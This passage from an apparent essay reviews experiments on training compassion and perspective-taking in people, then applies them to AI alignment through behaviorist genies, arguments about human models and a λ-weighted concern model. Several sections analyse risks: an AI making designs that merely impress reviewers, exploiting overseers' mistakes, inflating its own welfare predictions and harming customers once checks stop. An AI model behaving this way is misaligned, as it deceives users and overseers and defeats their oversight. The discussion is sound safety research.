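Perspective-taking was harder to change. Scores rose more after the Perspective module than after the Affect module (p = .018), but not clearly more than in the untrained group (p = .12). The gains were small, at 0.31 and 0.23 standard deviations in the two groups that took the Perspective module. The Presence module improved accuracy on an attention test but did not change compassion or perspective-taking.

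The Affect module separated the two targets more clearly than the Perspective module did. Affect raised compassion significantly more than it raised perspective-taking (p = .002), whereas Perspective's effects on the two did not differ significantly. In direct comparisons, each module improved its own measure more than the other module did. By Schmidt and Biafora's argument, a single underlying social skill couldn't produce that pattern, but it depends on a p-value of .049 and needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

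Affect training increased compassion but not affective sharing, which Trautwein and colleagues measured by how much worse participants felt after the videos about suffering than after the neutral ones. People can apparently come to feel more warmly towards others without sharing more of their distress.

*The Social Connectome*, a review, describes brain scans from the project showing that the Affect and Perspective modules led to different changes in how brain networks connect. These changes predicted changes in compassion and perspective-taking. The difference between the modules is weaker evidence than it sounds, since learning to juggle and studying for an exam also change the brain in different places.

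### Kinder feelings and kinder acts

Böckler, Tusche and colleagues (2018), in *Distinct mental trainings differentially affect altruistically motivated, norm motivated, and self-reported prosocial behaviour*, examined the same participants' behaviour. The researchers combined several measures into one score for altruistic behaviour. Participants divided money with strangers, chose how much of 50 euros to give to charity, and could help another player in a computer game to their own disadvantage. In separate questionnaires, they reported how helpful and caring they thought they were.

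| Module | Compassion ratings | Perspective-taking score | Altruistic behaviour | Self-described kindness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | no clear change | no clear change | no clear change | +0.27 |
| Affect | higher | no clear change | +0.30 | +0.40 |
| Perspective | higher | higher than after Affect only | no clear change | +0.36 |

The first two columns come from Trautwein and colleagues, and the last two from Böckler and colleagues. Gains are in standard deviations relative to the untrained group.

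Only Affect clearly increased altruistic behaviour, but the main tests compared each module with no training, so they don't establish that Affect increased it more than Perspective did. The group that went from Presence to Affect had the largest rise in compassion ratings but showed no significant change in altruistic behaviour over the nine months (p = .53), while the other two trained groups did. This could be chance, because Affect's influence on behaviour did not detectably depend on the order of the modules. It is still a reason not to use compassion ratings as a substitute for observing behaviour.

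Participants' descriptions of themselves were less reliable. All three modules led people to describe themselves as kinder, including the one that trained only attention. The participants whose self-descriptions improved most were no more likely than the rest to have become more generous (r = −0.02). Böckler and colleagues could not rule out that people were partly giving answers that made them look good.

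### Training people to share suffering

The ReSource project grew out of shorter experiments that compared compassion with sharing others' suffering. Klimecki and Singer describe one in *The Compassionate Brain* (2017). Participants spent about a week learning to feel other people's suffering as if it were their own, picturing people in turn and using sentences such as "I share your pain". They spent a second week on compassion, wishing suffering people well. A comparison group learned a technique for memorising lists. According to *A Systematic Review of Associations between Amount of Meditation Practice and Outcomes*, there were 25 women in the training group and 28 in the comparison group, and the researchers did not assign them at random.

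All of the women watched silent clips of people in distress, such as a woman crying after an earthquake, and of people doing everyday things. After the week of sharing, they reported more empathy and more negative feeling, even about the everyday clips. After the week of compassion, their negative feelings returned to the original level and their positive feelings rose. The original report, *Differential pattern of functional brain plasticity after compassion and empathy training* (2013), also reports that the two kinds of training increased activity in non-overlapping brain networks. Sharing engaged regions that respond to pain, while compassion engaged regions that other studies have linked to reward and affection.

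Klimecki and Singer conclude that compassion training can counteract the harm of sharing too much of others' distress. But compassion training always came second, and no group stopped the sharing exercise without starting compassion training, so the women's negative feelings might have faded anyway. An earlier experiment makes this more plausible. In *Functional Neural Plasticity and Associated Changes in Positive Affect After Compassion Training*, Klimecki, Leiberg and colleagues trained 28 women in compassion alone and 30 in the memory technique. Compassion training increased positive feelings towards people in distress but, contrary to the researchers' expectation, did not reduce negative feelings.

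The safer conclusion is that the two exercises shifted participants' feelings in different directions. That result fits Batson's view that feeling *for* someone is distinct from feeling *as* they do. It doesn't show that people can feel concern without sharing the other person's feelings, because the women in the compassion group still felt bad when they watched someone suffer.

### Distress, helping and aggression

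Klimecki and Singer hold that sharing another person's suffering can lead either to personal distress and a wish to withdraw or to concern and a wish to help. Their training experiment measured the women's feelings but not whether they wanted to turn away from the clips, so evidence on behaviour must be found in other research.

The women who trained in compassion or memory also played a computer treasure hunt that Leiberg, Klimecki and Singer designed to measure helping (*Short-Term Compassion Training Increases Prosocial Behavior in a Newly Developed Prosocial Game*, 2011). A player steers a figure through a maze towards a treasure worth half a Swiss franc and needs scarce keys to open the gates along the way. When another player gets stuck, the participant can use a key to free them, but may then lack one herself. The researchers did not mention helping in the instructions. Two to five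 days after training, the compassion group helped more than before, while the memory group did not. The increase was small and uncertain (p = .04 on a one-sided test, or about .08 on the usual two-sided test), though the difference between the groups after training was clearer.

Klimecki and Singer report that the women who practised compassion more also helped more. In Leiberg and colleagues' data, this correlation was significant only for rounds in which the other player had given no help and could not return any (ρ = 0.39, 19 women, another one-sided test). More importantly, the researchers compared compassion training with memory training, not with training in sharing others' feelings, so the result doesn't show that compassion makes people more helpful than sharing feelings does.

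The most direct evidence that distress and concern lead to different behaviour is a personality study by Klimecki, Patrik Vuilleumier and David Sander, which Klimecki and Singer summarise. Participants first depended on two other players. One shared money fairly and sent friendly messages, while the other took most of the money and sent insults. The participants then gained control of the game and could treat each player as they liked. Those who scored high on compassion and perspective-taking were more forgiving towards the unfair player. Those who reported more personal distress in their lives behaved more aggressively towards both players. This correlation doesn't show that distress caused the aggression, since irritable people may be prone to both.

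Together with the evidence from Stocks that distressed people tend to help only when they can't easily escape, this is a good reason to keep the two targets apart. A training programme that rewarded people for feeling others' pain could teach them to do so, yet leave them more upset and no more helpful.

### Replications and expectations

Other researchers have found similar effects on helping. *The Role of Compassion in Altruistic Helping and Punishment Behavior* describes a study that randomly assigned 56 adults to two weeks of training in either compassion or reappraisal, which means learning to think about upsetting events differently. Klimecki and Singer report that the compassion group then spent more of their own money to even things out between two strangers after one had treated the other unfairly.

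A study by Paul Condon and colleagues fits the ReSource results less well. People who had trained in compassion were more likely to give up their seat to someone on crutches, but so were people who had trained in mindfulness, which mainly trains attention. Böckler and colleagues point out that many mindfulness teachers instinctively mix in some kindness. ReSource tried to prevent this by telling teachers of its Presence module not to allude to compassion, according to *Differential Effects of Attention-, Compassion-, and Socio-Cognitively Based Mental Practices on Self-Reports*.

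*Boosting Empathy and Compassion Through Mindfulness-Based and Socioemotional Dyadic Practice* reports a later randomised trial that delivered the training through an app and used the same video test as ReSource. Compassion rose but perspective-taking did not. Affective sharing also rose, which it had not done after ReSource's Affect module. The trial had no course in perspective-taking, so it does not resolve the doubts about ReSource's result for perspective-taking training.

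In *The limited prosocial effects of meditation*, Kreplin, Farias and Brazil (2018) pooled randomised trials with healthy adults and found a moderate overall benefit that depended on the quality of the studies. Meditation increased compassion and empathy but did not reduce aggression or prejudice. If concern had really grown, people might also have treated those they dislike better.

Expectations could explain part of the benefit. People who have spent three months wishing others well know the purpose of the course, and will probably rate their compassion higher. In the study by Klimecki and colleagues, the researchers encouraged participants to use their training while they watched the final clips, so the ratings show what the women could feel when prompted, which may differ from what they would ordinarily feel. Training can also change how people understand the words on a questionnaire.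 Before compassion training, women who reported more empathy with the people in the clips also tended to report more negative feeling (r = 0.69). Afterwards this link had almost disappeared (r = 0.15), and the researchers suggest that the women had come to understand "empathy" as something warm.

ReSource gave participants no such prompt and defined compassion in advance. Trautwein and colleagues also argue that people trying to look good would have raised their ratings most for the videos about suffering, and the opposite happened. That makes this explanation less likely, although someone who had learned to wish everyone well might give higher ratings to all the videos. A stricter control gives the comparison group the same expectation. In *Effects of compassion training on brain responses to suffering others*, Ashar, Andrews-Hanna and colleagues (2021) gave one group a placebo described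 as oxytocin, a hormone that would make them more compassionate. Their trial had 57 people in three groups and used brain activity as the outcome, so it is too small and indirect to settle how much of the change in helping comes from expectation.

### People who already cared

The participants in these experiments already cared about others before training. They had volunteered for mental training, and the women in Leiberg and colleagues' study averaged about 27 on a scale of concern that runs from 7 to 35. Before any training, about two in five of these women gave a stranger exactly half of the money they could have kept. The researchers had also screened out people with marked alexithymia or depression, which probably excluded some people who respond little to others' feelings.

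The exercises rely on existing concern. Loving-kindness meditation, the core of the Affect module, begins with someone the participant already feels tenderly towards and extends that feeling to other people. A person who felt no tenderness for anyone would have no such feeling to extend. The experiments show that adults can widen or strengthen their concern, but not whether training could produce it in someone who had none.

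The same limit applies to the finding that Perspective raised compassion. Leiberg and colleagues cite an older experiment in which people who concentrated on the feelings of someone receiving electric shocks were willing to take more of the shocks themselves than people who stayed detached. Thinking about another mind can arouse concern in people who are disposed to feel it. A fraudster who took the Perspective course might only get better at fraud, which is the risk Jones and colleagues saw in training callous boys. Likewise, developers who improved a language model's perspective-taking could not count on concern to follow unless the model already gave some weight to people's welfare.

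## The case for limiting an AI's model of minds, and the case for concern instead

An AI system that gives no weight to people's welfare may become more dangerous as it gets better at perspective-taking, just as a fraudster would. One response is to limit how well it understands people. Alignment researchers proposed this before chatbots were common. They were thinking of an AI far better than people at science and engineering, which its makers might struggle to supervise.

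### The behaviorist genie

In writing on AI safety, a genie is an advanced AI that carries out limited tasks for its user. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's founders, proposed a genie with little knowledge of minds. *Behaviorist genie*, an entry in the online alignment encyclopaedia Arbital, defines it as an AI that its designers have kept from modelling minds in more detail than an approved class of models allows. The name alludes to the behaviourist psychologists of B. F. Skinner's time, who avoided talking about what goes on inside the mind. Such a genie might predict that people will leave a building when an alarm rings without representing their fear or their beliefs about the fire.

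The genie would have trouble deceiving or manipulating its programmers because its picture of people is so crude. It would also be unlikely to commit *mindcrime*, which here means simulating a person in such detail that the simulation can suffer. It could still understand materials and machines extremely well, which Arbital suggests would be enough for some very important achievements.

Designers could try to limit an AI's model of minds in two ways. They could have the system notice when something it is modelling is turning out to be a mind, and switch to an approved, simpler kind of model. Or they could use only algorithms they fully understand, shape the system's abilities by hand and never let it become good at modelling people. Both are hard because people affect so much of the world. A system that forecasts traffic or the price of wheat is partly forecasting what people will decide,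 so the designers would have to catch those cases too. Human monitors could approve each new subject before the system works on it, but they could not keep up if a new one came every second.

Even if the restriction worked, designers would still have to solve most of the problem of making an advanced AI that accepts correction. They would also lose some obvious ways for the system to work out what people value, which it may need to know even for a single task.

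The alignment researcher Paul Christiano commented on the entry that the idea wasn't worth thinking about until more urgent ones had run out. He argued that developers would give up so much usefulness that they would accept the restriction only in an extraordinarily well-coordinated world. He also doubted that it would help much, because if an AI is safe only as long as it doesn't think about people, it has a deep fault that will probably cause trouble in some other way. This is a good reason not to rely on ignorance alone, but a weaker reason to reject it as a second precaution, since developers can't be sure they have found every fault.

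### Independent checks and bugs

Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant made a broader case in *Thoughts on Human Models*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *February 2019 Newsletter* (2019) announced the essay as a call to prioritise "approaches that work well in the absence of human models". They used "human model" to mean anything in a system that predicts or imitates human judgement or behaviour. This includes perspective-taking, but also a program that only predicts whether people will approve of a plan.

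Kumar and Garrabrant's main argument is that an AI's work is harder to check when the AI models people. Suppose an AI designs a transport network for a new city, and human reviewers like the design. If the AI knows about transport but not about people, the reviewers' approval is good evidence that the network will work. If it also knows what people approve of, it may have produced a design that merely looks good to them. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who prepares for an exam by studying past papers, which makes the mark a weaker measure of how well the student knows the subject.

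Suppose half of an AI's designs are good, and reviewers approve all the good ones. If they also approve a tenth of the bad ones, 91 per cent of approved designs are good (0.5 ÷ 0.55). If the AI has learned what impresses reviewers and eight in ten of its bad designs get through, the figure falls to 56 per cent (0.5 ÷ 0.9). Approval is then weaker evidence that a design is good, even though the reviewers are just as careful.

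Removing human models would not fully solve this problem. Developers who keep rejecting flawed designs and rebuilding the system will tend to end up with one whose flaws they can't see. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this pressure to be weaker because it acts only when developers rebuild the system, not throughout the system's own search for a design.

The same argument applies to training for concern. A model that understands its judges can learn which replies they will find caring, so better perspective-taking could make concern more useful but harder to verify.

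Kumar and Garrabrant's other main argument is that bugs could do more harm in a system that understands people. Programmers might accidentally reverse the sign of a system's objective, so that it minimises what they wanted it to maximise. If the objective is to solve puzzles, the puzzles go unsolved, but if it is human welfare, and the system knows in detail what makes people's lives go well, the result could be horrific. More ordinary bugs could also be worse, because a system that understands people could work out which mistakes its overseers tend to make and exploit them.

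Concern also creates a danger, because someone who wants to control a system that cares about people can threaten to hurt them. Kumar and Garrabrant also mention mindcrime and the risk that a system that models people will develop parts with their own goals, though they think human models make the latter only slightly more likely.

### The costs of ignorance

Kumar and Garrabrant did not consider these arguments decisive, and they listed several difficulties with avoiding human models. It is unclear how anyone would put a system without them to good use. An AI that could prove any theorem or build anything atom by atom would still be unable to identify a better future. People who write down an objective usually leave out things they care about, and a system without a model of people can't fill the gaps. Even abstract puzzles contain some information about the people who set them. Modelling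 people may also be the best way to do many tasks. Kumar and Garrabrant concluded that developers should decide early whether to use human models, and then either model people very well or not at all.

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, added that keeping a system ignorant of people could make it less safe. Developers can sometimes train a system on its results without teaching it much about people, for instance by having a program test whether a chip design works. But a system can reach good results by bad reasoning, so developers may want people to judge the reasoning too. The system would then learn about the judges from their judgements. To keep it ignorant, developers would have to give up this oversight, even though the oversight might reduce the risk more than ignorance does.

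Shah agreed that a system with a good model of people is closer to being able to manipulate them. He thought the system's task mattered more than the source of its feedback, because physics requires little knowledge of people and marketing requires a lot, so he favoured using AI for technical work where possible. But he doubted that keeping a system ignorant of people would protect anyone if it were much cleverer than they are, because it could learn about them quickly once it had a reason to. He was also unconvinced by the argument about a reversed sign, because he did not expect developers to build a powerful optimiser, insert a formula for human values and then be unable to correct it.

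Garrabrant later said that the essay had left out his strongest reason, which was that there is no sharp line between helpful and manipulative reasoning about people, so an overseer would struggle to allow one and forbid the other. Reasoning about transistors is much easier to distinguish from reasoning about people, so an overseer could more easily enforce a ban on thinking about people at all. He admitted that he had no workable plan for what to do with the resulting system.

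Garrabrant's argument makes sense for an AI that designs transistors, but it offers little to the developers of a chatbot, which has to talk to people. Kumar and Garrabrant thought that an AI trained in an artificial, computer-generated world would be much less likely to acquire human models than one trained on human text and video. A language model already has human models by the end of pre-training, so its developers would have to remove them. Experiments are needed to find out whether they can do so without ruining the rest of the language model.

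### What a chatbot can do with an understanding of people

Much of a chatbot's usefulness depends on perspective-taking. Street (2024), in *LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment*, gives the example of a user who asks for help with a tax return and may want to find an adviser, fill in the form or learn how taxes work. A model that can infer the user's goal will give a better answer. It can also adjust an explanation to what the user already knows, or warn someone that a comment on a shared document will annoy the other writers. Developers increasingly train models on abstract principles such as fairness, and a model can apply these more sensibly if it can predict how its actions will affect people. It can also refuse to help when it infers that a user means to hurt someone.

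Some of the risks come from models misunderstanding people. If a user complains about their boss, a model with access to their email might send a resignation letter because it mistook the complaint for a wish to resign. Better perspective-taking would reduce this risk.

Other risks grow as the model gets better. Street describes a voter who wants to choose the best candidate for their community but prefers answers that don't challenge their political bias. A model that can predict which answers will please the voter may give those answers and leave the voter worse informed. It could also leave out facts in ways a user would struggle to notice, encourage an anxious person to rely on it, or gain an advantage over people in negotiations. Street cites simulations by Harmen de Weerd and colleagues in which agents negotiated better the more layers of "I think that you think" they could handle,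 up to five.

The benefits and the later risks often depend on the same inference. A model that realises a user is lonely can use that to encourage them to ring a friend or to keep them talking. Street also points out that a model should sometimes frustrate a user's goals even when it has understood them perfectly, as when the user wants to harm someone. Understanding the user isn't enough in such a case, because the model must also give weight to the person at risk.

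### Concern as a number

The rival proposal is to leave perspective-taking alone and train for concern. A simple formula puts the two proposals on the same footing. Suppose that a system picks whichever action has the highest value of

*own payoff* + λ × *estimated welfare of the other person*

Perspective-taking determines how accurate the estimate is, and concern is λ. At λ = 0 the system is indifferent to the other person, at λ = 1 it counts their welfare as much as its own payoff, and below zero it prefers them to be worse off. An AI system's "own payoff" is whatever training has led it to pursue, such as sales or high ratings, and the term doesn't imply that the system enjoys anything.

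In another example, an AI sales assistant gains 1 for each sale. Half of the customers would gain 4 from buying the product, and the other half would lose 6. A customer who doesn't buy gains and loses nothing. A model of minds lets the assistant tell the two groups apart, which raises the share of its pitches that succeed from half to all.

Without the model, the assistant can only use the average effect of a sale on a customer, which is (4 − 6) ÷ 2 = −1. A sale is therefore worth 1 − λ to it, which is 1 for λ = 0, 0.5 for λ = 0.5 and 1.5 for λ = −0.5. All three values are positive, so the assistant pitches to everyone in each case. Half of the customers buy and lose 1 on average, so average welfare across all customers is −0.5.

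With the model, a sale is worth 1 + 4λ to the assistant if the customer would gain and 1 − 6λ if the customer would lose. The assistant pitches only when this value is positive.

| λ | Sale to a customer who gains | Sale to a customer who loses | Who gets a pitch | Average customer welfare with the model | Average customer welfare without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | everyone | −1 | −0.5 |
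| 0.5 | 3 | −2 | only those who gain | +2 | −0.5 |
| −0.5 | −1 | 4 | only those who lose | −3 | −0.5 |

People who want to limit the model can point to the last column. An assistant that doesn't understand its customers does the same modest harm whether it is indifferent or malicious (meaning its λ has the wrong sign). One that understands them does twice that harm if it is indifferent and six times that harm if it is malicious.

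People who favour concern can point out that the same column contains no good outcome. At λ = 0.5, the ignorant assistant cares about its customers but still leaves them worse off on average, because it can't act on its concern. If λ rose above 1, it would stop selling altogether, which would raise average welfare only to 0. Only an assistant with both understanding and enough concern does any good. Its concern changes nothing until λ passes one sixth, where 1 − 6λ becomes negative.

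Which side is right depends partly on how sure developers can be of λ. Suppose they try to train an assistant with λ = 0.5, succeed with probability *p*, and otherwise produce an indifferent assistant. Average welfare with the model is then 2*p* − (1 − *p*), which exceeds the −0.5 without it when *p* is greater than one sixth. If failure instead reverses the sign of λ, average welfare is 2*p* − 3(1 − *p*), and *p* must exceed one half. These thresholds depend on the invented payoffs, but in general, the worse the possible failures, the more confident developers need to be before they let a system understand people well.

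The example also combines two skills that the model of minds provides, knowing who would benefit and knowing how to persuade. At λ = 0.5, an assistant that could tell customers apart but persuaded only half of them would produce an average of +1. An assistant that persuaded everyone but couldn't tell them apart would produce −1, because it would pitch to all of them. If developers could limit only persuasion, they would keep half of the benefit and, at λ = −0.5, halve the harm from −3 to −1.5. In practice the two skills overlap, because knowing what someone fears losing helps an assistant both understand their welfare and pressure them.

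### Testing the formula in simulations

Agents that follow a formula of this kind behave much as the example suggests. Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, had simulated agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma for 100 rounds. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate. If both do, each gets 3, and if neither does, each gets 1. If only one cooperates, that player gets 0 and the other gets 5. The agents weighted their partner's payoff by λ and their own by 1 − λ.

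When both agents had no concern for each other (λ = 0), they almost never cooperated, even if they could learn to predict what their partner would do. When both had λ = 0.6 and the same ability to predict, they both cooperated in 95 per cent of rounds. Prediction helped only a little, and mainly when λ was already close to the level needed for cooperation. The result shows that better prediction can't replace concern in this game, but it doesn't show that a trained neural network keeps the two apart, because the researchers had written λ into the agents as a separate number.

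The caring agents could also be exploited. Paired with a selfish partner, an agent with λ = 0.6 kept cooperating and scored about 5 points per round less than the partner. Against a partner who never cooperates, cooperating is worth 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 5 = 3 to the caring agent, while refusing is worth 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 1 = 1, so it cooperates even though it sees exactly what its partner is doing. A chatbot with that kind of concern would be easy to manipulate with a sad story, so developers would need to limit what concern for one person can make it do.

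A negative weight on the partner's payoff made almost no difference in this game, because a selfish player already makes the choice that hurts the partner. It made a large difference in the sales example. A negative weight is most dangerous when a system can single out the people it would harm.

Selfish motives can also produce some of the same behaviour as concern. Most of the agents looked only at the current round. When the researchers had an agent with λ = 0.3 look one round further ahead, against a partner that copied its previous move, its rate of cooperation rose from 47 to 95 per cent. Likewise, a shop assistant who depends on returning customers has a selfish reason to treat them well, but a fraudster who expects never to speak to his victim again does not.

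### Working out λ from behaviour

Developers can't look up λ in a language model, so they would have to infer it from the model's behaviour, where concern and understanding can be hard to separate. A sales assistant with λ = 0.5 might mistake the customers who would gain for those who would lose, and vice versa. It would then sell only to people the product harms, and average welfare would be −3, the same as with λ = −0.5. An observer who saw only the sales could not tell whether the assistant was well-meaning or malicious.

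In *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025) studied agents that also add a weighted share of others' rewards to their own, and tried to recover both the weights and the rewards from behaviour. Observing one group of agents is generally not enough, because different combinations of weights and rewards can produce the same behaviour. They proved that the rewards can be identified, up to a constant, by observing each agent in several sufficiently different groups. When the researchers built agents meant to be altruistic from estimates that confused the weights with the rewards, some of the agents worked against the others.

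Their method assumes that the agents know one another's rewards, so it doesn't cover the mistaken sales assistant, which misjudges people's welfare. To apply the idea to a language model, researchers would also have to test what the model believes about people's welfare, for instance by asking it to predict how customers will fare before it chooses whom to sell to.

A model may also have no single λ. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) describes models' choices in economic games with a weight that runs from 0, where only the model's own payoff counts, to 1, where only its partner's does. The paper estimates this weight separately for each game. It also includes a term for how much a model dislikes unequal payoffs, because a model might split ten tokens evenly out of a preference for equality rather than concern for its partner.

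### What carries over from people to machines

The clinical evidence seems to favour training concern for others. Some callous people understand those they harm, which may suggest that developers should leave perspective-taking alone and instil the concern those people lack. Part of this reasoning applies to language models, because nothing about them rules out the same combination of understanding and indifference. Antisocial groups also tend to be worse at perspective-taking than others, so they give no reason to think that limiting it would make a model safe.

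Research on ordinary people might suggest that a machine that understood people well would also treat them well. Hodges, Kezer and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Actual and Presumed Links between Accurately Inferring Contents of Other People's Minds*, collected 79 papers that used a well-known test of perspective-taking. Participants watch a recorded conversation and guess what a person in it was thinking at certain moments, and raters compare the guesses with that person's own report. Fourteen of the papers related accuracy to helpful or harmful behaviour, and in 13 of them more accurate people behaved better in at least some respect.

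Hodges and colleagues warn against reading much into this. Many of the 79 papers tested people with a reason to care, including 24 on romantic couples and six on caregivers or counsellors. People probably try hardest to understand someone when it serves a goal they already have. A counsellor's goal is to help, but a saleswoman who wants a commission will also listen carefully, and she may have learned that university staff always ask about schools when they buy a house. Street cites studies by Jon Sutton and colleagues in which children who led bullying were better at perspective-taking than their followers, their victims and the children who defended the victims.

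The analogy fails in other ways. A callous person wants money, status or excitement, which often conflict with other people's welfare. A language model's equivalent of these wants comes from its training. If the shop paid its assistant 1 for each sale that a customer was still glad of a year later, and deducted 1 for every other sale, an assistant with λ = 0 and a good model of minds would sell only to those who gain, and would reach the same +2 as the caring assistant. The two would differ only once the shop stopped checking, because the indifferent assistant would then no longer have a reason to turn anyone away.

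Evidence from brain injuries doesn't show how a language model is organised. An injury can impair perspective-taking and spare feeling for others, or the reverse, because the two depend partly on different brain regions. A language model learns about fraud and kindness from the same texts by the same procedure, and it may use many of the same parameters for both. Developers might therefore be unable to change a model's perspective-taking without also changing its concern for others, however separable the two are in people.

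Finally, copies of one model share its faults. A shop with a hundred human assistants has some who are caring, some who are indifferent and perhaps a few who are malicious, and the results average out. If the shop instead runs a hundred copies of one AI, they all have the same disposition, so nothing averages out. This strengthens the case for some limit on what a model can do with its understanding of people, even if developers are fairly confident in its concern for them.

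### Rules, honesty and obedience

Society relies on laws as well as concern to restrain people who understand others well. Callous salespeople mostly obey the law, and developers could likewise try to make an AI system safe with rules. Some rules require no perspective-taking. If every customer could return the product for a full refund, and the assistant lost its gain when they did, those who would have lost 6 would lose nothing. Average welfare would be +1 without a model of minds and +2 with one, even at λ = 0. Such rules work well when the harm is easy to foresee and undo. They help less when the victim doesn't notice the harm, or notices too late, like the old man who signs away his savings before an operation.

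A broader rule could forbid selling to anyone who would lose by buying. An indifferent assistant with a model of minds would then also reach +2, and a malicious one would sell to nobody, for an average of 0 instead of −3. The rule works only if the assistant can tell who would lose. It also makes the assistant's choices depend on people's welfare, so it is itself a simple concern analogue. A narrower rule, such as Jim Sinclair's rule of touching people who cry, would need less understanding but would go wrong with someone who hates being touched. A malicious assistant that understood people well could also look for harms that no rule covers.

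Honesty could prevent much of the harm that concern would prevent. If the assistant told each customer truthfully what the product would do for them, and they all understood and believed it, those it would leave worse off would decline to buy, even if the assistant didn't care about them. But an honest speaker can still choose which true things to mention, and a frightened patient may nod at an accurate explanation he hasn't followed. Honesty would prevent more harm if it also required the speaker to check that the patient understood and to volunteer what the patient would want to know. That stricter standard would require a good deal of perspective-taking, and some of the attention to the patient's interests that concern would supply.

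An obedient system acts with as much or as little concern for others as whoever instructs it, so its effects depend on whom it obeys. An assistant that always obeyed the shop would harm customers if the shop cared only about sales. One that always obeyed the customer would sell the product to people who were wrong about what was good for them, and would help a user who wanted to hurt someone else.

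Obedience has one advantage over concern, in that it lets people correct mistakes. The assistant with λ = 0.5 that confused the customers it should sell to with those it shouldn't would harm them as much as a malicious one, and more concern would only make it try harder to sell to the wrong people. It would stop if it also obeyed a manager who had noticed the complaints.

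## Designs for a counterpart of concern in AI

In a simulation, a programmer can give an agent concern by setting λ, the weight on other people's welfare. A language model has no such setting, so its developers need a procedure that produces an analogue of concern. Most proposals copy something that may make people care about one another, such as a habit of noticing others, a body that can be hurt, a brain that represents other people's pain much like its own, or a good character. Some proposals would produce affective sharing, others would produce concern, and some might produce only expressed warmth.

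### Making effects on others impossible to ignore

The psychopathic prisoners whom Drayton and colleagues tested could take another's perspective when told to, but did so less when not told to. If this is part of what makes people callous, developers could build an AI system that always considers how its actions affect others, a design that can be called forced integration. Before any action that might affect someone, the system would list its options and predict how each would turn out for the people involved. It would then add those predictions to its other reasons and choose the option with the best total. It could never skip the prediction, even when time was short or the prediction didn't serve its goals.

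Most people do something similar when a colleague makes a foolish remark in a meeting. They foresee that calling it foolish would hurt him, and they choose gentler words without deciding to consider his feelings.

The prisoners' results have another possible explanation, which reverses cause and effect. Children who enjoy other people's company and feel bad when they hurt someone have a reason to keep thinking about what others feel, and with practice this becomes a habit. Children who get little out of thinking about others' feelings practise it less. The weak habit would then result from weak social motivation, and forcing the habit on a callous person would only give him information he doesn't care about. Drayton and colleagues tested each man once, as an adult, so their data can't show which came first.

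Whichever explanation is right for people, forced integration in a machine guarantees that the system estimates the other person's welfare, but λ determines how much the estimate counts. In the sales example, the assistant with λ = 0 correctly identified which customers would lose and pitched to them anyway. Forced integration therefore targets concern only if the designers also set a positive λ. It then protects against a narrower fault, in which a system gives weight to people's welfare but skips estimating it when that would be inconvenient.

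The design could still fail if the system learned to make whatever predictions raise its score. If developers train an assistant's forecasts and sales tactics together, and reward it for sales plus *predicted* customer welfare, it can raise its score by predicting that every customer will be delighted. Training the forecasts separately, on how customers actually fared, would remove most of that incentive. In a language model, developers might implement the compulsory step by having the model write a few sentences about the people affected before it answers, but it could still give the answer it would have given anyway.

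### Machines with something to lose

Other researchers think that a machine can't care about anyone until it has something at stake itself. *Preventing antisocial robots* (Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues, 2023) proposed a route to artificial empathy that includes vulnerability. One of its coauthors, the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, had already described how to build robots with a sense of personal vulnerability. USC Dornsife, a college of the University of Southern California, explains the reasoning by comparing AI with human sociopaths, who feel little concern for other people's pain but fear the consequences for themselves. An AI system doesn't fear anything, and teaching it to predict emotions and respond suitably doesn't change that.

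Damasio's approach starts from homeostasis, the process by which a living body keeps conditions such as temperature and energy within the range it needs to survive. Kingson Man, who worked on both proposals, tested a simple version with Naoto Yoshida in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024). They modelled their first task on experiments in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. Two simulated agents each have an energy level that is either high or low. At every step, a high level has a 10 per cent chance of dropping, and it then stays low until the agent eats. One agent controls the food and can either eat it or pass it to its partner, which can do nothing. The round ends if either agent stays low for ten steps.

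Each agent has a *drive*, *D*, that measures how far it is from the state it needs. Here *D* is about 0.05 when energy is high and 3.0 when it is low. The agent with the food learns by reinforcement, and its reward at each step is proportional to the fall in its drive. Yoshida and Man varied two things. They could let the agent see its partner's energy level, and they could couple the two by making the agent's drive

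*D* = *D*(own) + 0.5 × *D*(partner)

| Condition | Sees partner's state | Partner's state affects own drive | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | no | no | rarely shares, rounds stay short |
| "Cognitive empathy" | yes | no | rarely shares, rounds stay short |
| "Affective empathy" | no | yes | shares often, whether or not the partner needs it |
| "Full empathy" | yes | yes | shares mainly when the partner is low |

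Without the coupling, an agent that could see its partner's need didn't help. This was bound to happen in this task, because an uncoupled agent gains nothing by passing food and runs a 10 per cent risk of going low itself. The two conditions with coupling are more informative. A coupled agent that couldn't see its partner's state still kept it alive, by giving it more food than it needed, while one that could see its partner's state helped at the right times. This agrees with the sales example, in which understanding helped nobody unless there was also concern, and concern was clumsy when understanding was missing.

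The pattern also held when the agent had to carry food along a corridor, and in an open field where an accident could leave either agent unable to move until the other fed it. The uncoupled agents did not learn to help in the field, even though a selfish agent might benefit from keeping alive a partner that could later rescue it.

Yoshida and Man call the coupling affective empathy and describe it as feeling what the partner feels. But the equation has the same form as the formula in the sales example, with 0.5 in place of λ, and it does not make the agent's own energy fall when its partner's does. The simulation therefore shows that a weight on another's welfare produces help, which supports concern as a target at least as much as it supports sharing feelings.

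The difference would matter if the agent had an easier way to lower its drive, as a visitor who can't bear an old man's fear can leave the ward. In these simulations the agent couldn't look away, so feeding its partner was the only way to relieve the part of its drive that came from the partner. A later experiment, in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025), comes closer to the problem because the agent no longer had direct access to its partner's energy level. Each agent displayed an "expression", a list of five numbers generated from its energy level. The agent learned to work out its own level from its own expression, then applied the same decoding to its partner's.

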